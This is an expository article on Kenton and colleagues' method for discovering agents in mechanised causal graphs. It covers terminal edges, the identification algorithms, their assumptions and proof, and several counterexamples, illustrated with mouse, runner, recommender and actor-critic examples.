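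This distinction has a practical meaning when trials are repeated. Suppose the experimenter repeatedly puts the mouse in the middle square, and the mouse can adapt its behaviour only in response to earlier trials.

- To intervene on $\tilde U$, the experimenter changes the odds for the cheese in every trial and lets the mouse learn.
- To measure $\tilde D$, the experimenter watches what the mouse does in a large number of trials after it has stopped learning. (Strictly, an exact measurement would take infinitely many.)
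- To intervene on $X$, the experimenter waits until the mouse has stopped learning and then moves it to the left square in a single trial.

With people, one can often skip the trials and simply tell them what has changed, as the organisers did when they announced the handicap.

Whether a system adapts to a change may depend on whether the experiment includes the process that created the system. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, making it colder. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. The policy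 is frozen once training ends, so a change to the environment reveals what the system was optimised for only if someone trains it again.

In games with several agents, some may know about an intervention while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to these cases by letting each agent choose its policy based on the interventions it can see.

Ryan Carey raised a more basic problem in a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), an Alignment Forum post that summarizes the paper. The test assumes that someone has already sorted the variables of a physical system into object-level variables and mechanisms. Carey doubted there is always a right way to do this. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He thought the definition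 mostly makes clear how hard it is to identify agents.

Tom Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but replied that repetition supplies one. An appendix to the paper shows how with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses an option $X$ and receives a reward $U$:

1. Draw two rounds, each with its own variables and mechanisms. The policy in round 2 depends on the option and the reward in round 1.
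2. Remove the round 1 option and reward from the graph but keep their effects. The influence of the first reward mechanism on the second policy, which used to pass through the first reward, is now a direct arrow.
3. Merge each mechanism in round 1 with its counterpart in round 2.

This leaves the graph $X \to U$ with a mechanism arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde X$. So for an agent that faces the same choice many times, one needs to know only the object-level variables and can work out the rest from how one round affects the next. Everitt answered that evolution did the adapting for a reflex or an ant, much as designers did for the thermostat. But nobody can run evolution's repeated trials, so Carey's objection still mostly applies to these cases.

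### Terminal edges

To cut a variable off from its children, Kenton and colleagues use what they call a structural mechanism intervention. This is a setting $\tilde v$ of a variable's mechanism that makes the variable independent of its object-level parents:

$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}^V, \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v)).$$

The variable can still be random. For example, if a prize is awarded by lottery, each runner's chance of winning is the same whether or not she is fit. Cutting $W$ off from all its children means intervening in this way on each child.

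The intervention has to be on the mechanism because the agent must know about it. If the organisers held the lottery in secret after the race, a runner who wanted only the prize would still have trained for it and responded to news about the training plan. She would look like someone who values fitness for its own sake.

A mechanism arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

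1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ under at least one set of structural mechanism interventions that cuts $W$ off from its children.
2. $\tilde V$ does not respond to $\tilde W$ under any set of structural mechanism interventions that cuts $V$ off from its children.

The first condition excludes variables that matter to the agent only as a means. Suppose the experimenter cuts the mouse's position off from the cheese by delivering cheese with probability 0.5 wherever the mouse ends up. Going right and going left are then both worth 0.5 for every value of $p$. The mouse has no reason to respond to the ice any more, so $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ is not terminal. (This takes for granted that the mouse does not switch between equally good options for no reason.)

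The result would be different if the mouse liked the right-hand square for its own sake, say because it is warm, and got a utility of 1 for being there. Going right would then have expected utility $p$ and going left $1-p$, with or without the cheese. When $p$ fell from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse would switch to going left even after the cut, so $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ would meet the first condition. In the original example, $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ meets this condition automatically because $U$ has no children to cut.

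The second condition concerns the variable that responds. The experimenter can cut the mouse's choice off from its position by tossing a coin to decide where the mouse ends up, whichever way it sets off. Going left and going right then have the same expected utility for every $q$, so the decision rule stops responding to the cheese distribution. The mouse responded to it only because of what its choice could affect. The arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ therefore meets both conditions.

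In the shorter account on DeepMind's website, Kenton and colleagues describe terminal edges by roughly the first condition alone. That is enough for the mouse, but not for the recommender system that Everitt and colleagues redesigned in 2021 to maximise predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Suppose its designers trained the click predictor on data from past users, as is common. If users' opinions reacted differently to posts, the data would change, and so would the predictor, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of influenced opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks.

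Influenced opinions have no children in the redesigned system's graph, so this arrow passes the first condition trivially. If that were the only condition, the test would label the users' opinions as a utility and the predicted clicks as a decision made to serve it. The arrow fails the second condition because the mechanism of predicted clicks still responds even though predicted clicks have no children. New data changes the predictor whether or not anything depends on its output. The only terminal edge runs from the mechanism of predicted clicks to the recommender's decision rule, so predicted clicks are the utility.

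The non-terminal arrow still matters because, together with the terminal edge, it forms a path from the way opinions react to posts, through the click predictor, to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this path to mean that the system is influencing users in a goal-directed way, since it would show different posts if the posts affected opinions differently. Under the 2021 criteria, the system had appeared to have no incentive to influence users. A predictor built in some other way would lack the extra arrow, but the ordinary causal influence diagram would be the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the graphical incentive criteria only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

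The test also provides the experiment that the runner example lacked. The organisers first make the prize a lottery and then introduce the harsh training plan, which swaps the chances of fitness. In a separate experiment, they keep the original plan and announce the handicap, which makes unfit runners more likely to win.

| What she values | Does the harsh training plan change her choice when the prize is a lottery? | Does the handicap change her choice? |
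|---|---|---|
| The prize only | no | yes |
| Fitness only | yes | no |
| Both, with the prize worth ten times as much | yes | yes |

Each row has a different pattern. In the last row, the lottery adds the same amount to both options, so training is better by 0.5 under the original plan and worse by 0.5 under the harsh one. The second condition holds for every "yes" in the table, because a runner whose training affected nothing would have no reason to prefer either training or resting.

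### From experiments to a labelled graph

Kenton and colleagues turn these definitions into two algorithms. The first draws the mechanised graph and marks its terminal edges, and the second derives the labels from that graph.

The method for finding the arrows is called leave-one-out causal discovery. To check for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, one fixes every other variable by intervention, sets $W$ to different values, and sees whether the distribution of $V$ changes. If it changes for at least one setting of the other variables, one draws the arrow. Fixing the other variables removes indirect effects. In the recommender, the way opinions react to posts affects the system's policy only through the click predictor, so it has no direct arrow to the policy.

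The test has to try different settings of the other variables because some settings hide an effect. If the ice made the mouse slip exactly half the time ($p = 1/2$), the difference $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ would be 0 for every $q$, and moving the cheese would change nothing. The influence of $\tilde U$ on $\tilde D$ appears only at other values of $p$.

Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Apply leave-one-out discovery to all the variables, object-level and mechanism alike.
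2. Sort the arrows into the three kinds. Stop with an error if an arrow belongs to none of them, or if some object-level variable does not have exactly one mechanism parent.
3. For each mechanism arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, fix all the other mechanisms, with those of $W$'s children at structural settings, and vary $\tilde W$. If $\tilde V$ responds under any such settings, mark the arrow as terminal.
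4. Do the same with the mechanisms of $V$'s children at structural settings. If $\tilde V$ still responds under any of them, remove the mark.

For the mouse, the first step has to check 30 ordered pairs among six variables. When a reader asked about the running time, Kenton estimated in the comments on the zac_kenton post that it grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. For each pair, though, the procedure as written may have to go through every combination of values of the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. According to the paper, faster discovery methods exist for those willing to make further assumptions. Everitt commented that he saw the value of the work as mainly conceptual, and that it hardly mattered whether practical algorithms existed.

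Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. If a terminal edge runs from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, the algorithm labels $W$ a utility variable and $V$ a decision variable. It labels everything else a chance variable. It then treats each group of decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, regardless of the edges' direction, as one agent and gives each agent its own colour. Finally, it removes the mechanisms, leaving a game graph, which is the object-level graph with these labels and colours.

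In the mouse example, the only terminal edge is $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. Algorithm 2 therefore labels $D$ a decision and $U$ a utility, leaves $X$ as a chance variable, and finds one agent. A causal chain whose mechanisms don't respond to one another has no terminal edges, so the algorithm finds no agents and returns the original causal graph.

One agent can also make several decisions. Kenton and colleagues describe a system that decides twice, and a human may override it each time. The system's decision rules respond to the mechanism for overriding, but only because the human's actions affect the final utility $U$. The terminal edges run from $\tilde U$ to both decision rules, which puts both decisions and the utility in one group.

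Their example with two agents is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action $A$, which affects a state $S$, and the state determines a reward $R$. The critic produces $Q$, a list that contains a predicted reward for each possible action. Let $Y = Q(A)$ be the prediction for the action chosen. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as simply wanting a high $Y$, and the critic as wanting an accurate one, so that the critic maximises

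$$W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic predicts a reward of 0.7 for the first action and 0.4 for the second, and the actor chooses the first. Then the way the state responds to actions changes, and the first action's reward falls to 0.2. If the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor keeps choosing the first action, since its $Y$ is still 0.7. Once the critic lowers that prediction to 0.2, the actor switches to the second. So there is an arrow from $\tilde S$ to $\tilde Q$ but none from $\tilde S$ to $\tilde A$. The arrow to $\tilde Q$ isn't terminal, because the critic's predictions would stop responding to $\tilde S$ if the reward no longer depended on the state.

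The terminal edges are $\tilde Y \to \tilde A$ and $\tilde W \to \tilde Q$. They aren't connected, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents, an actor whose utility is $Y$ and a critic whose utility is $W$.

Getting these labels wrong can make the 2021 incentive criteria give wrong answers. In 2019 Paul Christiano privately questioned whether incentive analysis based on causal influence diagrams was reliable. His example was a seemingly reasonable diagram of the same system in which the critic is the only agent. In that diagram neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from $Q$ to $W$, so the criteria imply that the system has no instrumental control incentive on either, yet the system as a whole is trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues answer that the diagram is wrong, since the test identifies the actor's choice as a decision too. The single-agent criteria then don't apply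 to the corrected graph, and Kenton and colleagues leave it to others to develop a multi-agent version.

### The best choice and the level of expected utility

Algorithm 1 registers a response only when the agent's decision rule changes. A change in how well off the agent is doesn't count. The mouse shows that the two can come apart in both directions, with $p$ fixed at 0.75:

| $q$ | Expected utility of going right | Expected utility of going left | Best choice | Highest expected utility |
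|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 | right | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | 0.70 |

Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the mouse's expected utility by 0.05, but it still goes right. If $q$ drops to 0.1 instead, the mouse goes left and, once it has adapted, has the same expected utility as it did at 0.9. An experimenter who tried only values of $q$ above one half would never see the mouse change direction, and would wrongly conclude that it doesn't care where the cheese is.

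Choices are still worth watching because an observer can see which way the mouse goes without knowing which variables are its utilities. To measure the mouse's expected utility, she would already need to know which variables those are. This circularity made the 2021 criteria unsuitable for finding the labels.

The price is that the test can miss something the agent values if no available change makes a different choice best. Take a runner who values fitness and the prize equally, so that her utility is $X + U$. Suppose the organisers can set the chance of winning to any value $a$ for fit runners and any value $b$ for unfit ones. Under the original training plan, the advantage of training is

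$$(0.8 - 0.3)(1 + a - b) = 0.5\,(1 + a - b).$$

This is never negative, because $b$ can exceed $a$ by at most 1. In the extreme case, where every unfit runner wins and no fit runner does, she is indifferent and would rest only if she broke ties in favor of resting. The handicap lowers her expected utility from 1.30 to 1.00, but she still trains, just as a runner who didn't care about the prize would.

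## When the test is correct: assumptions, proof and graphical conditions

The child-cutting test can miss a utility, as it does for the runner who values fitness and the prize equally. In principle, it could also label something the agent doesn't value as a utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that neither mistake happens under five assumptions.

They begin with a weaker guarantee, which covers decisions only. Algorithm 2 will identify a decision variable if

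- the model includes a utility variable that the decision affects, or at least something on the path between them
- the agent cares enough about that variable for its mechanism to shape her behaviour
- some available mechanism intervention changes her best policy
- the experimenter carries out the intervention in a way that lets her respond.

Under these conditions alone, the algorithm may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The five assumptions rule out these false positives and ensure that the utility labels and colours are also correct.

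### The five assumptions

The assumptions are about a mechanised game, which is a mechanised causal model with the true labels attached. The experimenter is trying to recover these labels.

Let $\mathbf{D}^A$ and $\mathbf{U}^A$ be the decision and utility variables of agent $A$. Link a decision $D$ in $\mathbf{D}^A$ to a utility $U$ in $\mathbf{U}^A$ whenever some directed path from $D$ to $U$ avoids all of $A$'s other utilities. The result is $A$'s agent subgraph. Putting the agent subgraphs of all the agents together gives the decision-utility subgraph. The assumptions are then:

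1. Each connected piece of the decision-utility subgraph is the agent subgraph of a single agent, and it contains at least one decision and one utility.
2. Under any set of mechanism interventions, every agent maximises her expected utility in every decision context, given what the others do.
3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference over decision rules. If several rules are optimal in all contexts, she picks the first of them in that order.
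4. If a terminal edge runs from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, then $V$ is a decision.
5. For each variable $V$ and each deterministic function $f$ of its parents, some setting of $\tilde V$ makes $V = f(\mathrm{Pa}^V)$. If $V$ has no parents, $\tilde V$ can fix it at any of its possible values.

Under Assumption 1, the agent can affect each of her utilities by a route that doesn't pass through another utility. The runner who values both fitness and the prize violates this assumption because her only route to the prize, $D \to X \to U$, passes through fitness, so the prize has no link to any decision. The theorem therefore doesn't cover her, and the test misses the prize when she values the two equally.

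Suppose the organisers could also award the prize based on whether a runner turned up to training. This adds an arrow $D \to U$, and Assumption 1 holds. The organisers could then make everyone equally fit and give the prize to whoever rested. A runner would rest, even if she valued the prize much less than fitness, because her fitness would no longer depend on her choice.

Assumption 1 also lets the experimenter tell the agents apart. If one person makes two unrelated decisions, this kind of experiment cannot distinguish her from two people who make one decision each. Kenton and colleagues therefore assume that only separate agents reason about their decisions independently.

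Assumption 2 is that the agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others' in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the game that one can solve without knowing about the rest. In the story of Alice and Bob's tree, suppose that Alice never poisons the tree and that it never falls sick by itself. Bob's plan for a sick tree then has no effect on his expected utility, so he could switch from one foolish plan to another when the experimenter changed something irrelevant, and Algorithm 1 would draw an arrow to his decision rule. The assumption rules this out by requiring good decisions in every decision context, meaning every combination of values that the agent may observe. Bob must therefore have a plan that would be right if the tree did fall sick.

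Some games have no subgame perfect equilibrium, and Assumption 2 is false in those games. Fox gives an example in a chapter on agents who forget what they knew or did. However, the assumption is stronger than the proof requires. Each comparison in Algorithm 1 fixes every mechanism except the one that might respond, so the agent whose rule is free faces an ordinary decision problem. Such a problem always has a best answer when the number of options is finite.

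Assumption 3 rules out switching between equally good options. This matters because the test often creates ties on purpose. When the organisers award the prize by lottery, a runner who wants only the prize is indifferent between training and resting. The assumption is that she won't start resting just because someone has told her about the harsh training plan.

Assumption 4 allows a chance variable's mechanism to respond to other mechanisms, but not for the sake of something downstream. The click predictor from the previous section satisfies it. The assumption would fail if a coach designed the runner's training plan to win her the prize and the model left him out. He would change the plan after hearing of the handicap, but would have no reason to if fitness had no effect on the prize. The edge from the prize's mechanism to fitness's mechanism would then be terminal, and Algorithm 2 would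 label fitness a decision. This label is wrong if fitness is a chance variable in the true game, although it is reasonable in the sense that the coach did decide how fit she would be.

Assumption 5 requires the experimenter to be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way she likes, and to let the agent know. This includes decisions, so while testing Alice, the experimenter must be able to make Bob follow any plan for the tree, even an absurd one.

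### The theorem and its proof

By the theorem, if a mechanised game satisfies all five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers the true game graph, with the correct arrows, labels and colours.

In a game graph, the arrows into a decision represent what the agent can observe, though she may ignore some of it. Every such arrow still shows up as a causal effect, because Assumption 5 lets the experimenter impose a decision rule that depends on every observation.

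For the utility labels, we first show that the algorithm finds every utility. Let $U$ be a utility of agent $A$. By Assumption 1, she has a decision $D$ and a directed path

$$D \to X_1 \to \dots \to X_k \to U$$

that avoids her other utilities. Choose two possible values of each variable on the path and, for simplicity, call them 0 and 1. By Assumption 5, the experimenter can then do the following:

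1. Make each $X_i$ copy the variable before it, and make $U$ copy $X_k$.
2. Fix every variable off the path at a constant. This includes $A$'s other utilities and any children of $U$.
3. Let $A$ choose her decision rule. Her total utility is $D$ plus a constant, so by Assumption 2 she always chooses $D = 1$.
4. Change only the mechanism of $U$, so that $U = 1 - X_k$. Her total utility is now $1 - D$ plus a constant, so she always chooses $D = 0$.

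Her decision rule changed in response to $\tilde U$ while $U$ was cut off from its children, so $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ meets the first condition for a terminal edge. For the second condition, suppose the experimenter cuts $D$ off from its children. The decision then affects nothing, so at any setting of $\tilde U$ all decision rules have the same expected utility, and by Assumption 3 she keeps the same rule. The edge is therefore terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels $U$ a utility.

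In the mouse example, this construction removes the ice and moves the cheese. With $p = 1$, the mouse always lands where it intended. Going right is then better than going left by $(2p-1)(2q-1) = 2q - 1$, which is $1$ if the cheese is always on the right and $-1$ if it is always on the left. The proof uses these extreme settings so that no other influence can outweigh the change.

Now let $W$ be a variable that no agent values, and suppose, for contradiction, that $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is terminal. By Assumption 4, $V$ is a decision $D$ of some agent $A$. Fix all mechanisms except $\tilde W$ and $\tilde D$, with $W$'s children at settings that ignore $W$. Suppose for the moment that $D$ isn't one of those children. Changing $\tilde W$ from $\tilde w$ to $\tilde w'$ can then change $W$ but nothing else. So for every decision rule $\pi$ and every context $\mathrm{pa}_D$,

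$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}^A \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, \mathrm{do}(\tilde w)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}^A \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, \mathrm{do}(\tilde w')],$$

where $\mathcal{U}^A$ is the sum of $A$'s utilities. The same rules are optimal before and after the change, and the fixed order picks the same one. Hence $\tilde D$ doesn't respond, which contradicts the supposition that the edge was terminal.

The decision labels are easier to justify. Assumption 1 gives every decision a path to one of its agent's utilities, so the same construction produces a terminal edge into the decision's mechanism. Assumption 4 is that no other variable gets the decision label, so this half of the result is assumed rather than proved. The theorem is therefore more informative about utilities than about decisions.

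The colours depend on terminal edges, which connect each agent's decisions to her utilities. Assumption 1 ensures that all of an agent's variables are connected to each other and none is connected to another agent's.

The theorem applies only to models that already contain the agents' utilities as variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) lists this requirement as a disadvantage of the method, along with the lack of a definition of what makes a variable a mechanism.

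### A decision that observes the variable

The proof does not cover the case where $D$ is a child of $W$, meaning that the agent observes $W$ before deciding. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows why this case needs care.

An agent has to guess the result of a fair coin toss, $Z$, which is 0 or 1. She can't see the coin, but she sees a sensor reading $W$ before making her guess $D$. Her utility $U$ is 1 if $D = Z$ and 0 otherwise. The arrows are $Z \to W \to D$, $Z \to U$ and $D \to U$. Her expected utility depends on how often the sensor matches the coin.

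| Probability that $W = Z$ | Guess what the sensor shows | Guess the opposite | Ignore the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the experimenter rewires the sensor so that it is usually wrong, and tells the agent, the agent reverses her rule. So there is an arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde D$. But the arrow shouldn't be terminal, because the agent cares only whether her guess is right, not what the sensor shows.

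To check, we have to cut $W$ off from its children. Its only child is $D$, and a structural mechanism intervention on $D$ means setting $\tilde D$ to a rule that ignores the sensor, such as always guessing 1. But $\tilde D$ is also the variable whose response we wanted to measure. Once we have set it, it can't respond to anything, so the arrow fails the first condition and $W$ isn't labelled a utility.

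Followed literally, the pseudocode of Algorithm 1 gives this result, because it intervenes on the mechanisms of all of $W$'s children, which here include $\tilde D$. Someone implementing it less literally might leave $\tilde D$ free, reasoning that it is the variable being measured. The sensor has no other child, so no child would be cut and the agent would still reverse her rule. The second condition would also hold, because she would have no reason to change her guess if the payoff no longer depended on it. The algorithm would therefore label the sensor reading a utility. The theorem's proof would also fail, because it relies on changes to $\tilde W$ not affecting $W$'s children.

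The label is thus trivially correct, because the experimenter has taken the decision away from the agent. Covering the sensor would be more informative. The agent could still choose any rule that doesn't use the reading, and each of those is worth 0.5 however reliable the sensor is, so she wouldn't respond to the rewiring. This isn't strictly a structural mechanism intervention, because it restricts $\tilde D$ without setting it, but it gives the same result, and here the result depends on her preferences.

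If the agent observes $W$ when making the decision $D$, the arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde D$ cannot be terminal. This doesn't cause the test to miss any utilities. The graph has no cycles, so $D$ cannot affect $W$. If the agent values $W$, then by Assumption 1 she has some other decision that affects it, and $W$ gets its utility label from the terminal edge into that decision's rule. For example, a doctor may value her patient's recovery and also observe it before deciding whether to send him home. Recovery would get its utility label from her earlier choice of treatment.

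### Reading the mechanism arrows off the game graph

A modeller can use an existing game graph to work out what Algorithm 1 would find. Lemma 3 of Kenton and colleagues gives a condition for each type of arrow. Let $D$ be a decision of agent $A$ in a game that satisfies Assumptions 1–5.

1. For any other variable $Y$, Algorithm 1 draws an arrow $\tilde Y \to \tilde D$ if and only if $Y$ is s-reachable from $D$.
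2. If $Y$ is one of $A$'s utilities, the arrow $\tilde Y \to \tilde D$ is terminal if and only if some directed path from $D$ to $Y$ avoids all of $A$'s other utilities.

Koller and Milch devised s-reachability for games, but *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the same logic applies to single-agent models.

One direction of the first part follows from writing out the agent's problem. Fix the other mechanisms at $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ and the mechanism of $Y$ at $\tilde y$. In each context $\mathrm{pa}_D$, her rule must solve

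$$\max_\pi \sum_d \pi(d) \sum_{\mathbf{u}} P(\mathbf{u} \mid d, \mathrm{pa}_D, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{\mathbf{w}}, \tilde y)) \sum_i u_i,$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ lists the values $u_i$ of those of her utilities that $D$ can affect. If $Y$ isn't s-reachable, then $D$ and its parents d-separate the mechanism of $Y$ from those utilities. The probabilities in the formula are therefore the same for $\tilde y$ and for any other setting $\tilde y'$. Since the two problems are identical, she chooses the same rule, and Algorithm 1 draws no arrow.

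For the other direction, Kenton and colleagues use the construction from Koller and Milch's completeness proof. Completeness guarantees only that some assignment of probabilities and utilities makes $Y$ matter to $D$. This is enough for the lemma, because Algorithm 1 draws an arrow if the decision rule responds under at least one setting, and Assumption 5 lets an experimenter create the required assignment. Koller and Milch wrote their construction for a case where $Y$ is a decision, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it doesn't use that fact.

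The sensor example shows that this step needs slightly more than Assumption 5 provides. The sensor reading is s-reachable from the guess through the path $\tilde W \to W \leftarrow Z \to U$, which is open because the agent observes the collider $W$. But the agent responds to a change in the sensor only if the coin $Z$ is random. If the experimenter fixed $Z$ at 1, the agent would know this and guess 1 whatever the sensor showed. Assumption 5 guarantees only deterministic settings, so to ensure that the arrow appears, the experimenter must also be able to leave the coin random. The theorem's proof avoids this problem because its construction uses only copying, inverting and constants.

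The first part of the lemma also depends on the kind of rationality assumed. Hammond and colleagues give a general recipe for deriving such criteria. The recipe is to list the fewest probabilities that determine which decision rules count as rational, then use a graphical test to find which mechanisms can change any of them. For an agent who does her best in every context, the list contains the probabilities of her utilities given her decision and observations. If she only has to do well in contexts that actually arise, mechanisms that affect which contexts arise may also be relevant. Bob, for instance, could have any plan for a sick tree if no tree ever fell sick, so Alice's decision rule would help determine which of his policies were acceptable.

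Kenton and colleagues turn the lemma into an algorithm that goes from a game graph to a mechanised graph. Algorithm 3 works like this:

1. Give each variable $V$ a mechanism parent $\tilde V$.
2. For each agent $A$, each of her decisions $D$ and each other variable $V$, draw an arrow $\tilde V \to \tilde D$ if $V$ is s-reachable from $D$.
3. Mark the arrow as terminal if $V$ is one of $A$'s utilities and some directed path from $D$ to $V$ avoids her other utilities.

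For the mouse, both position and cheese are s-reachable from the choice of direction, so the algorithm draws $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. It marks only the second as terminal. (In the 2022 version, the pseudocode omits the requirement that $V$ be a utility, although the accompanying text includes it. Without the requirement, the arrow from the mouse's position would be terminal too, since a directed path leads from $D$ to $X$.)

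The lemma also limits the principle of independent causal mechanisms, the usual assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged and that knowing one reveals nothing about the others. Neither part holds for a decision rule and the mechanisms s-reachable from it. For example, someone who learned that the runner had switched to resting could infer that something about the training plan or the prize had changed. Kenton and colleagues expect the principle to fail for sociological data and for data that reinforcement learning systems generate during training. They hope Algorithm 1 can identify which mechanisms violate the principle, so that people can apply it to the rest.

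### Going back and forth

Algorithm 2 turns a mechanised graph into a game graph and Algorithm 3 does the reverse, so we can ask whether applying both returns the original graph. Here $a_1(\mathcal{M})$ denotes the mechanised graph that Algorithm 1 finds for a game $\mathcal{M}$, and $a_2$ and $a_3$ denote the results of Algorithms 2 and 3.

If one starts from a game graph $\mathcal{G}$ that satisfies the assumptions, the answer is yes:

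$$a_2(a_3(\mathcal{G})) = \mathcal{G}.$$

Neither algorithm changes the arrows between object-level variables. By Assumption 1, each decision has a path to one of its agent's utilities that avoids the agent's other utilities, and each utility has such a path from one of the agent's decisions. Algorithm 3 therefore marks at least one terminal edge for every decision and every utility, and none for chance variables. Algorithm 2 recovers the labels from these edges, and the way the edges connect determines the colours.

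Starting from a mechanised graph $\mathcal{C}$ is harder, because it can contain information that a game graph has no place for. Kenton and colleagues state that

$$a_3(a_2(\mathcal{C})) = \mathcal{C}$$

if two conditions hold. First, $\mathcal{C}$ must be $a_1(\mathcal{M})$ for some game $\mathcal{M}$ that satisfies Assumptions 1–5. Second, every mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism must also have an incoming terminal edge. By Assumption 4, this means that only decision rules respond to other mechanisms.

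The recommender system that maximises predicted clicks fails the second condition. The mechanism of its click predictor has an incoming arrow from the mechanism of users' opinions, but no incoming terminal edge. Algorithm 2 correctly labels the predicted clicks a utility and then discards the mechanisms. The resulting game graph doesn't show that the predictor was trained on past users, so Algorithm 3 leaves out the arrow from the opinion mechanism to the predictor mechanism. That arrow was the only evidence that the system adapts to the way posts change people's opinions.

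When both conditions hold, Kenton and colleagues regard the two graphs as equivalent descriptions of the same system, one physical and the other decision-theoretic. Their algebra for the second equation uses both parts of Lemma 3.

### Utilities in a chain

The second part of the lemma, as stated in the paper's 2022 version, fails when one of an agent's utilities affects another. This counterexample isn't from the paper either.

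An agent makes two decisions, $D$ and $D'$, each 0 or 1, without observing anything. She has two utilities, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and maximises their sum. The arrows are

$$D \to U_1 \to U_2, \qquad D' \to U_1, \qquad D' \to U_2.$$

The decision $D$ affects $U_2$ only through $U_1$, so the agent subgraph has no link between $D$ and $U_2$. But it links $D$ to $U_1$, and $D'$ to both utilities, so it is connected and Assumption 1 holds. Without $D'$, $U_2$ would have no links, and the example would violate the assumption as the runner example does.

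According to the lemma, $\tilde U_2 \to \tilde D$ isn't terminal, because the only path from $D$ to $U_2$ passes through $U_1$. But suppose the experimenter sets the mechanism of $U_1$ so that $U_1 = D$, and then changes the mechanism of $U_2$ from a constant 0 to $-10 \cdot U_1$.

| Setting of $U_2$ | Total utility if $D = 0$ | Total utility if $D = 1$ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | 1 | $D = 1$ |
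| $-10 \cdot U_1$ | 0 | $-9$ | $D = 0$ |

A change in the mechanism of $U_2$ changes the agent's decision, and $U_2$ has no children to cut. If the experimenter makes $U_1$ independent of $D$, $D$ no longer affects either utility and the agent stops responding. The arrow meets both conditions in the definition, so it is terminal.

The mistake first appears in the theorem's proof, in the argument about colours. Kenton and colleagues claim there that every terminal edge matches a link in some agent subgraph, and cite the earlier parts of the proof. Those parts show only that a terminal edge runs from a utility to a decision, which is also true here. The lemma then uses the stronger claim.

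We can now go through the results one by one to see which of them the example affects.

| Result | With this chain of utilities |
|---|---|
| Labels from Algorithms 1 and 2 | still correct |
| Colours from Algorithms 1 and 2 | still correct, though the proof needs a change |
| Terminal edges in Lemma 3 | a path that avoids the other utilities is sufficient but not necessary |
| From game graph to mechanised graph and back | still returns the original |
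| From mechanised graph to game graph and back | can lose a terminal mark |

The labels stay correct because the extra edge runs from a true utility to a true decision. The colours also stay correct, because such an edge can't connect two agents. If $U$ belongs to another agent and the experimenter has cut off its children, changing $\tilde U$ changes nothing that $A$ values, so $A$ doesn't respond. The extra edge therefore only connects variables that were already in the same group.

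The failure in the last row is a counterexample to the second equation. The example satisfies both of the equation's conditions, since only the two decision rules respond to other mechanisms and both have incoming terminal edges. Algorithm 2 recovers the right game graph, but Algorithm 3 then draws $\tilde U_2 \to \tilde D$ without marking it as terminal, so the result differs from the graph that Algorithm 1 found.

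Letting the path pass through other utilities would not repair the lemma, because the result would then depend on the utilities' numerical values, which the graph doesn't show. Suppose that $U_1$ can be 0 or 1, that $U_2$ can only be 0 or 0.5, and that the experimenter can use only deterministic settings. If $D$ affects $U_1$, the choice that makes $U_1 = 1$ gives a total of at least 1, and the other choice gives at most 0.5. If $D$ doesn't affect $U_1$, it doesn't affect $U_2$ either. The agent therefore never responds to the mechanism of $U_2$ when making the decision $D$, and Algorithm 1 draws no arrow at all. This also contradicts the first part of the lemma, since $U_2$ is s-reachable from $D$. Algorithm 1 still labels $U_2$ correctly, because the experimenter can hold $U_1$ constant and test $U_2$ through the other decision, $D'$.

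A simpler repair is to bring back the old rule that utility variables have no children. No path to a utility can then pass through another utility, so the clause about avoiding other utilities makes no difference. In this example, following the rule means replacing $U_1$ with a chance variable $X$ and adding a childless utility $V$ that copies it. The paths from $D$ are then $D \to X \to V$ and $D \to X \to U_2$. The path from $D$ to $U_2$ no longer passes through a utility, and the lemma correctly predicts a terminal edge.

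The same redrawing makes Assumption 1 hold for the runner who values both fitness and the prize. Her fitness $X$ becomes a chance variable with two utilities downstream, the prize $U$ and a new variable $V$ for what fitness is worth to her. But Assumption 5 then requires that the experimenter can hold $V$ constant while $X$ varies, which is impossible if $V$ is just her fitness under another name. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises a similar objection to models in which the relation between two utility nodes is logical rather than causal, because the mechanisms of such nodes aren't independent.

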